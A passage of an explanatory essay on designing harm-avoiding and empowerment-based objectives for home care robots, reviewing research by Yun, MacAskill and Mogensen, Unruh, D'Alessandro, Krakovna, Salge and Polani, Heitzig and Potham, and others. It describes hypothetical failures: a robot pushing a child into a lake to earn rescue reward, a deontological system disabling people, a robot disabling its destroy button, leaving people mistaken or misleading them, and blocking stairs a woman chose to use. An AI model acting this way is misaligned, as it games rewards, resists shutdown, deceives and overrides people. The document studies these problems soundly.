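The sponge example suggests a better limit, which is to hold the robot responsible for whatever its task leaves behind, however long the damage takes to appear. But what that covers depends on how the company defines the task. Delivering a cup ends when the woman has the cup, but if the task is to look after her, her strength is part of it, and a robot that has done all the carrying for eight years cannot simply stop. The badly fixed shelf might fall after the woman has died and the company has scrapped the robot, and it could even injure a child who was not yet born when the robot put it up.

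### Credit for a rescue

If a designer rewards a robot for preventing harm, the robot can earn reward by creating harm to prevent. In *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022) imagine a robot nanny beside a lake. A child in the water scores −0.2, because the child is wet and might drown, and a rescued child scores 0.5. Leaving a dry child alone scores 0. A robot that looks one step ahead does not push the child in, because that would score −0.2. If it looks two steps ahead and is confident of the rescue, pushing the child in and pulling them out scores 0.3. Over a longer horizon, it can do this repeatedly and gain another 0.3 each time.

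Yun and colleagues respond by scoring the whole sequence of events instead of adding up a score for each state. Taking the average does not remove the reward for pushing a dry child in. Leaving the child alone averages 0, one push and rescue averages (0 − 0.2 + 0.5)/3 = 0.1, and doing it twice raises the average to 0.12. They therefore propose a score based on blame:

$$\sigma_{\text{blame}}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\big(0,\,u(w_i)\big)$$

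Here u(wᵢ) is the score of the i-th state, and |K| is the number of states in the sequence with negative scores. If there are none, blame is zero. Good states add nothing to the sum. The sum also leaves out the starting state, w₀, so the robot isn't blamed for conditions that already existed. They also try a version in which a bad state counts for less each time it recurs.

| Starting with a child in the lake | Sum | Average | Blame | Blame, repeats count less |
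|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot rescues the child | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| It rescues the child, pushes them in and rescues them again | 0.6 | 0.15 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| It goes home | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Both blame scores rank the single rescue first, but they work badly over a long sequence because they divide by the number of bad states. Under the simpler version, the first push after a rescue lowers the score by 0.1 and the eleventh lowers it by about 0.0015. Under the other version, three pushes score −0.054, slightly better than −0.056 for two, so the robot improves its score by pushing the child in a third time.

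Yun and colleagues list nine properties that a good scoring rule might have, and none of their three rules has them all. No rule could have all nine, because one property requires any single-state sequence to score zero and another requires it to score the same as that state. They present the paper as a call for more research and suggest that a full solution would have to consider causation and intention.

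In this example, a simpler repair is to score the rescued child 0, the same as a child who never fell in. Rescuing the child still scores higher than leaving the child in the water, and a push followed by a rescue now scores −0.2. The original numbers reward the robot for the rescue itself, although a rescued child is no better off than one who never fell in.

A care robot could create danger much more slowly. Suppose it earns a point for each fall it prevents. At 80 the woman stumbles twice a year, and at 88, after years in her chair, she stumbles 20 times. If the robot catches her every time, it earns ten times as many points a year because she has become weaker. A blame score would correct this only if the robot's model showed that its own help had caused the extra stumbles; otherwise they would count as dangers it had not created.

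### An argument for doing almost nothing

A ban on causing harm seems safer than a reward for rescues, but MacAskill and Mogensen argue that over a long enough horizon it leads to paralysis. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Everyday acts slightly change the timing of other people's days. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises an egg, and so which child is born.
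2. Everything that child does is then partly a result of the act, as is everything her descendants do. Some of them will cause fatal accidents and others will save lives.
3. Nobody can foresee these effects, so there is no more reason to expect harm than benefit, or to expect more harm from going out than from staying at home.
4. Causing a harm is worse than allowing an equal harm, and the reason against causing it is also stronger than the reason for causing an equal benefit.
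5. The unforeseeable effects matter far more in total than the foreseeable ones, such as having milk in the house.
6. People should therefore do as little as possible, so that they merely allow whatever harm comes.

They estimate that an act which affects 700,000 days of people's lives has probably changed who is conceived. (Disturbing one day for each of ten people counts as ten days.) One trip to the shop may not affect that many. But a company with 50,000 home robots, each slightly changing two people's days every day, would reach 700,000 in a week.

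The problem grows with the horizon. Suppose a trip to the shop eventually causes N harms and N benefits of one point each, and the objective gives harms that the robot causes a weight of 1 + λ. The trip's long-run score is then

$$N-(1+\lambda)N=-\lambda N$$

If the robot stays on its charger, it merely allows N harms and N benefits, which cancel out. If λ is 1 and N is 1,000, the milk would have to be worth 1,000 points to justify the trip. Counting another century of consequences increases N without increasing the milk's value.

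Someone might try to restore the balance by claiming that causing a benefit is also better than allowing one. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with an example in which you can use a vial of medicine to save one person, or leave it for somebody else to use to save five. You should clearly leave it, so saving people yourself does not carry the same extra weight as killing them yourself.

Another objection is that the later accidents are the drivers' fault, but harm can count against someone even when it results from another person's choices. Most people think it wrong to sell weapons to a murderous dictator, for example, even though he gives the orders and even if he would otherwise buy them elsewhere.

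MacAskill and Mogensen think the absurd conclusion that we should sit still shows that ordinary beliefs about harm need revision. The way out they find most promising is to aim at improving the very long-term future, for instance by reducing the risk of human extinction. The expected long-run benefits could then outweigh the harms, even though harms count for more. This approach permits only acts with that purpose, so a care robot would have to leave the woman and work on preventing pandemics.

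### People who would not otherwise exist

The definitions of harm in earlier sections compare a person's condition with what it would otherwise have been. If someone exists only because of the act being judged, there is no other condition to compare with. This is the *non-identity problem*, which Derek Parfit made famous.

Imagine that a company's robots use a cleaning fluid that slowly contaminates a town's water. Sixty years later, everyone under 50 has a mild illness. The robots have also changed residents' daily schedules so much that none of these people would have been conceived without them. Their lives are still worth living, so none of them is worse off than she would otherwise have been. An objective based on that comparison would record no harm to them.

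The comparison leaves out more and more people as time passes, but MacAskill and Mogensen argue that this happens too slowly to answer the paralysis argument. If a changed conception produces a careless driver who kills a cyclist, the cyclist might well have existed anyway. MacAskill and Mogensen expect that hundreds or thousands of years will pass before everyone affected by an act also owes their existence to it.

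The designer could instead count some conditions as harmful without any comparison. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh (2020) defends a hybrid account on which a person is in a harmed condition if she suffers or has lost wellbeing. The illness would then count as harmful even for people who would not otherwise exist. But every life includes some suffering, so under this definition every new life involves some harm.

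### Acts that raise nobody's risk

The most direct reply to the paralysis argument restricts the ban on causing harm. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, argues that if an act does not increase anyone's risk of harm, judged before it takes place, the reason against causing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. A trip to the shop may lead to a stranger's death in 2090, but beforehand it was just as likely to prevent that death. The distant effects therefore give no reason to prefer staying at home, and needing milk can be reason enough to go.

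Unruh's 2020 thesis limits the ban to harms that are foreseeable or follow directly from the act. When a driver hits a pedestrian, for example, the neighbour who delayed her with a chat has not done the harm. But Unruh thinks any plausible limit of this kind would still include the harms in the paralysis argument, so she does not rely on the simpler reply that the later deaths are too remote to count.

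A robot could apply the rule by estimating each person's risk if it acts and if it does not. For a stranger in 2090 the two estimates are the same, so the designer needs no cut-off date. For the woman they differ, because ten years of having cups fetched for her might raise her chance of losing the ability to walk from 30 to 50 per cent. The rule therefore still covers her slow decline, provided that the robot assesses the habit as a whole, since the increase averages only about 0.005 percentage points a day.

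The two estimates for the stranger would rarely be equal, because forecasting software produces small random differences, so the designer would have to decide which differences to ignore. Many useful acts also raise someone's risk a little. For example, a robot going to the shop might bump into a pedestrian. Unruh allows people to impose limited risks through everyday behaviour, but a programmer needs to know how large a risk is allowed.

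The rule also depends on what the robot knows. MacAskill and Mogensen describe a self-driving ambulance that will run over a pedestrian if necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. If everyone in town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, buying the ambulance may lower everyone's risk, but they still think the town would be wrong to use it. Once the ambulance is heading for a particular pedestrian, her risk is plainly higher than if it stopped, so the rule can permit the purchase and then forbid running her over.

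Kowalczyk (2022) argues in *People in Suitcases* that attempts to combine a ban on causing harm with acting in everyone's interest have serious problems when there are several decisions over time. In an example from the online essay *the best argument against deontology is about suitcases*, three people are in suitcases, and nobody knows who is in which. Pushing one suitcase off the top of a track kills the person inside and saves the two at the bottom, which cuts each person's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3. If a robot opens the top suitcase first, pushing it raises an identified person's risk from 0 to 1. A robot whose objective is to save the two therefore has a reason not to look. Similarly, a company whose robots may do anything not known to raise someone's risk has a reason not to study how ten years of robot help affects people's legs.

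### Fewer future lives

A person who reaches an absurd conclusion can reject one of the premises, but a machine might act on the conclusion. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, warns that nobody can rely on an AI system to have the common sense and self-doubt that stop people from following their principles into disaster. He worries most that a powerful system that gives much more weight to harms than to benefits might conclude that there should be fewer future people, or none.

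Suppose a life contains 100 points of good and 20 points of suffering. If causing suffering counts as harm with a weight of 1 + λ, creating that life scores 100 − 20(1 + λ), which is negative when λ is above 4. With λ at 100, as in the drug-dose experiment, the good would have to be at least 101 times the suffering to avoid a negative score. If the objective counts only harm, every new life lowers the score, so the score is highest when there are no future people. A care robot with such an objective might refuse to book a fertility appointment for the woman's granddaughter.

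A comparative definition of harm would avoid part of this problem, because the child would not otherwise exist and so an ordinary life does not make her worse off. But D'Alessandro also describes an argument by the philosopher David Benatar about the people and animals the child would harm, many of whom would exist without her. D'Alessandro accepts Unruh's reply to the paralysis argument. That reply does not settle the question of births, because some suffering is a foreseeable part of almost any life.

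A ban on causing harm is usually interpreted as applying only to an agent's own acts. A system under this ban might refuse to book an appointment that would help someone have a child, but it would have no duty to stop people from having children. D'Alessandro finds two gaps in this protection against interference. First, the system may expect people to use it, or a later version of it, to create vast numbers of new lives. If it aims to minimise its own future violations, disabling ten billion people now could score better than helping to create 10²³ lives later. Second, it might try to persuade people to stop having children, which may break no rule. A very persuasive system might need to convince only a small group of leaders.

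One could reduce the weight on harm. If harms count double, the life in the example scores 100 − 40 = 60, so creating it is permissible. But killing one person to save three then scores 3 − 2 = 1, so it is also permissible, and the extra weight was supposed to prevent such trades. D'Alessandro does not rule out a setting that avoids both problems, but says it is unclear what it would be.

The designer could also add strict rules that override everything else, such as "never kill anyone" or "never promote an end to births". The system's duty against harm might then require something that one of these rules forbids, leaving the system with a conflict it cannot resolve. The designer must also specify how the system should treat acts that carry only a risk of breaking a rule.

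### How small a risk is small enough

If "never kill anyone" bans every act with some chance of killing someone, it bans almost everything, so the rule can't help a robot choose what to do. A cup can shatter, a robot's battery can catch fire, and a robot that stays on its charger may leave the woman lying on the floor.

One alternative is a fixed threshold, such as ignoring any chance of death below one in a million. MacAskill and Mogensen object to this with an example. Pressing a button would give you a small benefit, but has a chance just below the threshold of killing one person. Just before pressing it, you learn that it would kill a million people instead. The probability is the same, so a fixed threshold still permits you to press the button, although the expected number of deaths has risen from about one millionth to about one.

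A threshold also gives the robot no way to choose between options that are all above it. D'Alessandro points out that if a system has to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction, choosing the thousand deaths is crucial. He adds that any threshold will be arbitrary. Philosophers have proposed more complicated rules, but he reports that none has won wide acceptance or escaped counterexamples.

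The designer could cap expected harm, so that the permitted probability falls as the harm grows. If the limit is one in a million for one death, it would be one in a trillion for a million deaths, which resolves the button case. But if the cap covers every distant consequence, the paralysis argument applies again, because a trip to the shop may lead to many deaths over the centuries. Combining the cap with Unruh's rule would avoid this by counting only increases in people's risk.

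The designer still has to choose whether the cap applies to each act or to the whole ten years. Suppose a robot has a 1-in-20,000 chance of scalding the woman each time it brings her a hot drink, and the designer sets the cap at 1 in 10,000. Every drink passes if the robot checks them one at a time, but at five a day for ten years, the chance that it scalds her at least once is about 60 per cent. If the same cap applies to the whole period, the robot may bring her at most two hot drinks in ten years.

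## Protecting people's options instead of measuring harm

Every cap and penalty described so far needs a number for how badly off a person is. Some researchers avoid that number by having the robot protect what people are able to do, leaving people to decide how they use those abilities. Nobody then has to define injury for a broken hip to count against the robot, because a woman with a broken hip can reach fewer places.

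### From broken vases to the next cook

A robot that earns points only for crossing a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its way. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a general penalty for such damage in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). The robot loses points for situations that it could have brought about from a baseline state but can no longer bring about now. It loses points for breaking the vase because it can no longer bring about any situation in which the vase is intact. A robot that had to prevent every irreversible change would have a reason to stop people from eating, because eaten food can't be restored. To avoid this, Krakovna and colleagues compare each action with a baseline of doing nothing at that step.

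*Attainable utility preservation*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalises actions that greatly change how well the robot could pursue a range of other goals. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), an action that greatly affects many such goals probably also affects what people really care about. That paper extends the method by adjusting the penalty's weight while the system runs, which guarantees a limit on the rate of violations.

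Comparing single steps can miss slow damage, as Krakovna and colleagues later showed in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). The yearly comparison of the woman's mobility missed half of the harm in the same way. Simulating what happens if the robot stops acting catches many delayed effects, but not all, so Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing the present with a world in which the robot did nothing from the beginning.

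Penalties of this kind usually protect the robot's own abilities. It could put all the woman's cups on the top shelf without losing points, as long as it could still reach them itself. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) protect other people's prospects instead. When their robot finishes a task, it earns extra reward based on how well others can be expected to do from then on. "Caring coefficients" set the weight of its own reward and of theirs. One version averages over what others might want, and another uses the worst case. A third takes away reward for leaving others worse off than at the start but gives none for leaving them better off. A fourth counts the tasks that other people could still begin.

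In a simulated kitchen, an indifferent robot took its salad ingredients and left the fridge open. The rest of the food spoiled, so the next cook could not make a meal. The considerate robot avoided this. In some cases it also did better than a robot that judged the next cook's prospects by its own abilities. But Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that other people act only after the robot has finished, and a robot that works beside a woman for ten years has no such end point.

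### Empowerment in place of the Three Laws

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, doubt that anyone can define harm precisely enough for a machine. Lawyers still argue over what the word covers, and a robot perceives the world very differently from a person. They propose using *empowerment*, a measure that Polani had introduced with Alexander Klyubin and Chrystopher Nehaniv in 2005:

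$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

A is what the person does in situation s, and S′ is what she perceives afterwards. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing her action reduces uncertainty about the result. The formula takes the maximum over all ways of choosing actions because it measures what she could do, not what she will do. If she has four actions with four different results, her empowerment is 2 bits. If she has fallen and stays on the floor whatever she tries, it is zero. It is also zero if she is dead, so the robot needs no separate rule against killing her.

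Salge and Polani loosely match three versions of empowerment to Asimov's laws. The First Law corresponds to raising the human's empowerment, the Second to keeping the robot responsive to the human's actions, and the Third to preserving the robot's own empowerment. In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's path but cannot damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximises it will stand there and let her pass.

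They don't present this as a complete ethics for robots, and they call the time horizon a critical limitation. Several of their examples look only two or three steps ahead. A robot that looks only that far ahead might stop a bullet, but it could not recognise that something unwelcome now will help a person later. They compare this with environmental laws, which restrict what people may do today in order to prevent damage over decades.

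### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replaced empowerment with a count of goals. Their robot does not try to learn what a person wants, because preferences change and her behaviour does not reveal them reliably. It protects her ability to reach whatever she might want. Her power in situation s is

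$$W_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

A goal g is a condition of the world that person h might want, such as being in the garden. V is her chance of reaching it if she tries, reduced for each step of delay. The robot estimates this chance from a model of her mistakes and habits, other people's behaviour, and its own plans.

Suppose the woman can reach, with certainty, any of eight places where she might want to be. The sum is 8, so her power is 3 bits. If weaker legs halve her chance of reaching each place and ζ is 2, the sum is 8 × 0.25 = 2 and her power is 1 bit. With ζ at 1, she would still have 2 bits. A higher ζ therefore gives reliability more weight, and Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be above 1.

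The next formula combines people's power at one moment:

$$U(s)=-\Big(\sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h(s)}\Big)^{\eta}$$

When ξ is 1, each person adds 1 divided by her effective number of goals. Someone with two goals adds 1/2 and someone with 100 adds 1/100, so the score depends mostly on the people with the fewest goals. A larger ξ strengthens the protection for them.

The parameter η discourages the robot from making everyone's power low at one time in exchange for more at another. Suppose the mother and daughter each have two goals this year and four next year. The yearly sums are 1 and 0.5. If they take turns, so that each year one has two goals and the other has four, both sums are 0.75. The two plans score the same when η is 1. When η is 2, the first plan scores −(1 + 0.25) = −1.25 and taking turns scores −(0.5625 + 0.5625) = −1.125, so the robot prefers taking turns.

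Finally, the objective adds these scores over time with a discount factor:

$$V_r=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,U(s_t)\Big]$$

The robot maximises this total only "softly", meaning it usually but not always takes the best-scoring action. In Heitzig and Potham's experiment, it was 32 times as likely to choose an action as an alternative with twice the expected loss. They use soft maximisation partly because their measure probably omits something important, which a strict maximiser might destroy. The drawback is that the robot sometimes takes an action it has scored as worse.

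### A person's last choice

Suppose the mother and daughter each have one bit, a choice between two goals. With ξ at 1, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot takes away the mother's last choice, her term rises to 1. The daughter's term shrinks as she gains options but never reaches zero, so however much she gains, the sum stays above 1 and the robot's score is worse than before.

This protection fails as soon as a third person can gain. With one bit each, three people give a sum of 1.5. If the mother loses her last choice while the daughter and a neighbour rise to 3 bits each, the sum is 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, which is an improvement. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham prove that, if everyone starts with one bit, gains to k other people cannot make up for one person's loss as long as

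$$k\le 2^{\xi}-1$$

When ξ is 1, k is 1. Protecting her against gains to seven others requires ξ to be at least 3, and for 50,000 customers ξ would have to be about 15.6.

People with more than one bit have less protection. If the mother has ten goals and the daughter 20, the robot improves its score by taking one from the mother whenever this gives the daughter six more. Heitzig and Potham list such redistribution as a possible effect of their objective. They say it is unclear whether this is undesirable, since it happens only when total power rises by their measure, though the mother might consider it undesirable.

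### The pill, the question and the button

Heitzig and Potham also worked out what the robot would do in invented situations. In one, it can give a woman a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. Having the pill slightly increases her power because it gives her another option. Taking it would leave her with a single goal, staying alive. If she has 100 goals without the pill and the discount factor is 0.99, the robot gives her the pill only if the chance that she takes it at any step is below about one in a million.

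The same calculation applies to ordinary risks. Suppose the woman needs the stairs to reach half of her 100 goals, and a bad fall would permanently leave her able to reach only one. With one-day steps and a factor of 0.99, the robot blocks the stairs if the daily chance of such a fall is above about 1 in 10,000. If the designer raises the factor to 0.9999 to protect her later years, the limit drops to about 1 in a million. The robot would block the stairs to protect her from any risk above the limit, whether she had overlooked that risk or accepted it.

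The robot sometimes asks for confirmation before it obeys a person. Suppose she gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of getting what she wants by 1 per cent. If the robot obeys at once, her discounted chance of success is 89.1 per cent. Asking once raises it to 96.4 per cent and asking twice to 95.8 per cent, so the robot asks once. Heitzig and Potham calculated in their 2025 paper that it would ask twice, but that calculation left out the delay from the first round of questions.

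The robot also avoids offering too many choices. If β measures how reliably she picks the option she wants, the best number is about

$$k\approx\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With β and ζ both at 2, this gives about six options. With 20, she would make so many mistakes that her effective number of goals would fall from 2.1 to 1.6. Similarly, if each of two buttons makes the robot do a different task, the robot has a reason to label the buttons and commit itself to the labels. She can then get either task for certain, so her power is 1 bit. If she has to guess, she has a one-half chance of getting whichever task she wants, and her power is −1 bit.

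When two people compete for a resource, the robot usually splits it equally unless small amounts are nearly useless. Suppose an hour of help gives someone 1 bit but half an hour gives only a quarter of a bit. Giving one person the whole hour yields a sum of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and splitting it yields 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. The robot favors the lower sum, so it helps only one of them. That might suit a mother and daughter who could take turns, but the formula for a single moment doesn't ensure that they do.

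Heitzig and Potham also gave the imaginary robot a pause button and a button that destroys it. The robot usually keeps the pause button working and disables the destroy button. In one case, the woman can reach 100 goals with the robot's help, and the robot expects a 0.1 per cent chance at each step that she would destroy it. It leaves the destroy button working only if she could still reach at least 92 goals without its help. If the expected chance is 1 per cent, it always disables the button. A woman who had come to depend on the robot would therefore be the least able to get rid of it.

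### One locked door

The 2025 paper includes one experiment, in a simulated grid of cells. A locked door separates a person from the cell she wants to reach. The robot does not know which cell that is, so it treats every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, which differed only in their random starting conditions, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

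The robot learned to pick up keys and open doors, though it was not rewarded for either, because this gave the simulated person access to more cells. The measure can therefore produce useful help without any guess about what a person wants. But the test used one map and one simulated person, so it could not show how the robot divides power between people. It also left out ageing, injury and pain. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper extends the theory but adds no experiment, and they call for tests with real people and for independent attempts to make the approach fail.

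### Power on loan from the robot

The measure of a person's power includes what she can do with the robot's help. The robot can therefore make up for the woman's lost strength by carrying her, as it can under London and Heidari's conditions, and she keeps all 3 bits. Salge and Polani's measure also includes the robot's help, because a robot that responds reliably extends the effects of her actions. Neither measure shows her decline as long as the robot keeps working.

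Heitzig and Potham propose that the robot should plan for its own breakdown. Suppose she can reach eight goals while it does everything for her, and seven while it coaches her, because coaching takes up part of her day. If it breaks down, she can reach one goal in the first case and four in the second. With ξ and η at 1, the scores are:

| Plan | Robot working | Robot broken |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything for her | −1/8 | −1 |
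| Coach her | −1/7 | −1/4 |

Coaching has the higher expected score if the robot expects to be broken more than about 2.3 per cent of the time. A small allowance for breakdowns can therefore give the robot a strong reason to keep her able to walk.

Discounting can cancel that reason. Suppose the robot is certain to work until the company withdraws it on a known date. With one-day steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the days after day 374 together carry less than 2.3 per cent of the total weight. If the withdrawal date is later than that, the robot does everything for her until it is withdrawn. Heitzig and Potham point out that delaying the effects of every action equally would not change the robot's preferences among those actions. That doesn't help here, because the benefit of doing everything for her comes now and the loss comes later.

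They suggest making the assumed breakdown rate higher than 1 − γ. In this example, the rate would be above 1 per cent a day, so the robot would plan as if it had about 100 days left. It would then coach her, but it might also waste effort preparing for a breakdown that is unlikely for years. They also suggest having the robot assume a small chance of turning into a machine that minimises people's power, which would discourage it from gaining too much control over her home.

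The designer could instead forbid the robot to let long-term power fall below its starting level. Heitzig and Potham warn that this constraint might be impossible to satisfy. It probably would be for a woman of 80 unless the designer allowed for ageing, and allowing for ageing brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

### Pain and television channels

The objective has no term for pain. If the robot's grip hurts the woman every morning but never stops her from doing anything, her power stays the same. The designer could add "being free of pain" to the list of goals, but if the list has 100 goals, losing that one reduces her power only from 6.64 to 6.63 bits. Pain counts for more if it makes her too tired to go out or too distracted to choose well.

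Her power also depends on how the designer divides the world into goals. Suppose she can reach ten goals today, and the list counts 50 television channels as separate goals but the neighbours' house as only one. A television raises her power from 3.3 to 5.9 bits, whereas being able to visit the neighbours again raises it only to 3.5.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of distortion. One of their remedies is to make every possible state of the robot's model a goal, but the result would then depend on how finely the model divides up the world. They also suggest giving more weight to goals that the person seems to have. That would make the neighbours' house count for more relative to the television, but the robot would have to infer her preferences after all.

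### Taking turns and keeping secrets

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power at each moment before adding up the moments, which can hide what happens to someone over her whole life. Suppose that under one plan, the mother has two goals and the daughter eight in each of two years, and under another, they swap numbers in the second year. Each year's sum is 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625 under both plans, so the robot is indifferent between them, even though the mother has less in both years under the first.

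The 2026 paper describes the reverse order, which adds up each person's losses over her life before combining the totals across people. Without discounting, the mother's total under the first plan is 1 and the daughter's is 0.25. If they swap, each has 0.625. With ξ at 2, the designer squares the totals and adds them, which gives 1.06 for the first plan and 0.78 for swapping. The robot prefers the swap because its result is lower. This version better fits an objective about whole lives. Heitzig and Potham chose the other order mainly for practical reasons, such as giving standard learning methods a single score to use for each moment.

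Either order could reward deception. Heitzig and Potham analyse an example in which two people each decide whether to insist on their own plan or give way. Suppose they are the mother and daughter deciding how to spend an evening. If one insists and the other gives way, the first is certain to get what she wants and the second has a one-in-three chance. If both give way, each has a three-in-four chance, and if both insist, each has a one-in-six chance.

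If the two people predict each other correctly, one insists and the other gives way. But if each wrongly expects the other to insist, both give way. With ζ at 2 and the other parameters at 1, the robot's score is then −3.6 instead of −10. The robot therefore has a reason to leave both people mistaken, or even to mislead them. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people expect of each other and what the robot predicts they will do.

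### Helping one person at another's expense

A robot that empowers only its owner can make other people less able to act. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (first titled *When Empowerment Disempowers*). They placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 random five-by-five grids, where the user and bystander each tried to reach their own goals with boxes and walls in the way. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment, while others learned to infer the user's goal and help with it.

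Yang and colleagues counted the bystander as disempowered if he had less influence over where he would be in three steps than he would have had with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of grids in which this happened, out of 100 per row.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
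| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one grid, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal itself for the rest of the run. Assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander whenever he moved near the user. Yang and colleagues think these assistants treated his movements as interference. The assistants that maximised empowerment assumed he would move at random, so they had less reason to freeze him. More ability did not always mean more damage to the bystander, because its effect depended on the assistant's objective.

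These figures also depend on the baseline. In another grid, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never frees him because doing so wouldn't benefit the user. The baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which sometimes frees him by accident, so leaving him trapped counts as disempowering him. The result might have been different if the baseline had been an assistant that did nothing.

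Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 grids where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander, this assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals. Yang and colleagues add that there is no obvious right way to weight the two people, and that with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

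A simple sum would allow the assistant to take away the bystander's last choice if the user gained enough. Heitzig and Potham's formula forbids this when there are only two people, provided the robot's model includes both.

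## Measuring and predicting harm that builds slowly

Whether a robot protects the woman's options or her wellbeing, it needs to estimate how its help affects her. A bruise appears the next morning, but if her legs weaken over ten years with a robot, it is hard to tell whether they would have weakened without one. She can live those ten years only once, with the robot or without it, so any estimate of how the alternative would have gone has to come from other people, early warning signs or a model.

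### What a perfect trial leaves open

Researchers could recruit several thousand 80-year-old women, give a random half of them a robot, and check ten years later who can still climb the stairs. Because chance decided who got a robot, the two groups should be alike in other ways, and the difference between them is the robot's average effect. Suppose 70 in 100 women with a robot can climb the stairs, compared with 60 in 100 without one.

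On average, the robot helped. But as with the two treatments earlier, the averages only limit how many people it could have harmed. If h is the number of women per 100 who cannot climb the stairs because of the robot, the possibilities are:

| | Can climb with a robot | Cannot climb with a robot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can climb without one | 60 − h | h | 60 |
| Cannot climb without one | 10 + h | 30 − h | 40 |
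| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

No cell can be negative, so h can be anything from 0 to 30. If h is 0, the robot helped ten women and harmed nobody. If h is 30, it helped 40 and harmed 30. Recruiting more women would make the 60 and the 70 more precise, but it wouldn't narrow this range.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that these are the tightest limits such data allow. If p₀ is the share of people who do well without the treatment and p₁ the share who do well with it, the share harmed lies between

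$$\max(0,\;p_0-p_1)\quad\text{and}\quad\min(p_0,\;1-p_1)$$

His example is a website test in which half of users click, whichever version of a page they see. The new version may have changed nobody's behavior, or it may have persuaded half the users to click and put off the other half.

Information about people before the trial can narrow the range. Suppose half the women were active at 80 and half were frail. Among the active, 90 per cent can climb the stairs without a robot and 80 per cent with one, so the robot harmed between 10 and 20 per cent of them. Among the frail, the figures are 30 and 60 per cent, so it harmed between 0 and 30 per cent. The overall averages are still 60 and 70 per cent, but the share harmed now lies between 5 and 25 per cent. We can therefore conclude that the robot harmed someone, which we could not do from the overall averages alone.

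Kallus found the same pattern in data from a French experiment on counselling for unemployed people. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would slightly raise the share who found work within six months. The lower limit on the share harmed was zero without personal details but above zero with them, so the change would leave some people unemployed who would otherwise have found work. The data still could not identify those people. In general, the range of possible values for the share harmed shrinks to a single number only if everyone with the same recorded characteristics would have the same outcome under at least one of the two options.

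Counting the people who end up worse off can also hide harm that a designer could remove. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) separates a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate step. In one of its examples, each effect harms half the population, but the other effect offsets that harm, so nobody is worse off overall. Similarly, a care robot might save a woman from a disabling fall but leave her unable to use the stairs because she walks less. She is no worse off than without the robot, but she would have been better off with one that caught her and also kept her walking.

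The trial randomises who gets a robot, but not how much each woman walks. Yan and colleagues can therefore calculate only limits for each route, and to do so they must assume that no unmeasured factor affects both a woman's walking and her later condition. Undiagnosed arthritis could easily be such a factor.

Over ten years, deaths make even the averages hard to interpret. If the robot prevents fatal falls among the frailest women, more of them will survive to 90 in the robot group. That group's survivors could then be weaker on average even if the robot had weakened nobody. The result would also take ten years to arrive, and by then the company would probably be selling a different robot.

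### Early measurements in place of late results

Researchers who cannot wait for a long-term result use a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement that predicts it. Grip strength is a common choice for older people because it is quick to test. Leong and colleagues (2015), in *Prognostic value of grip strength*, followed about 140,000 adults in 17 countries for a median of four years. The risk of death was 16 per cent higher for every 5 kg less grip strength.

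A forecast of this kind combines older records with a short trial. Suppose the records show that 70 per cent of women who walk at least 3,000 steps a day at 81 can climb the stairs at 90, compared with 30 per cent of those who walk less. In a one-year trial, 60 per cent of women with a robot reach 3,000 steps, compared with 50 per cent of those without. The forecast for the robot group is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 per cent, and for the others it is 50 per cent. The researchers can therefore predict a gain of four percentage points nine years before they could measure it.

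The calculation assumes that the robot affects the later result, Y, only through the early measurement, S. If A records whether a woman has a robot, then

$$P(Y\mid S,A)=P(Y\mid S)$$

Once we know her step count, knowing whether she has a robot must not improve the forecast. The link between steps and stairs must also be the same for robot users as for the women in the older records.

Early measurements can predict long-term outcomes well. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combined several early measurements from a job-training experiment in California and found that a year and a half of employment data would have been enough to estimate the programme's average effect on employment over nine years. The researchers could check this because they had data for all nine years, but nobody has a comparable record for home robots.

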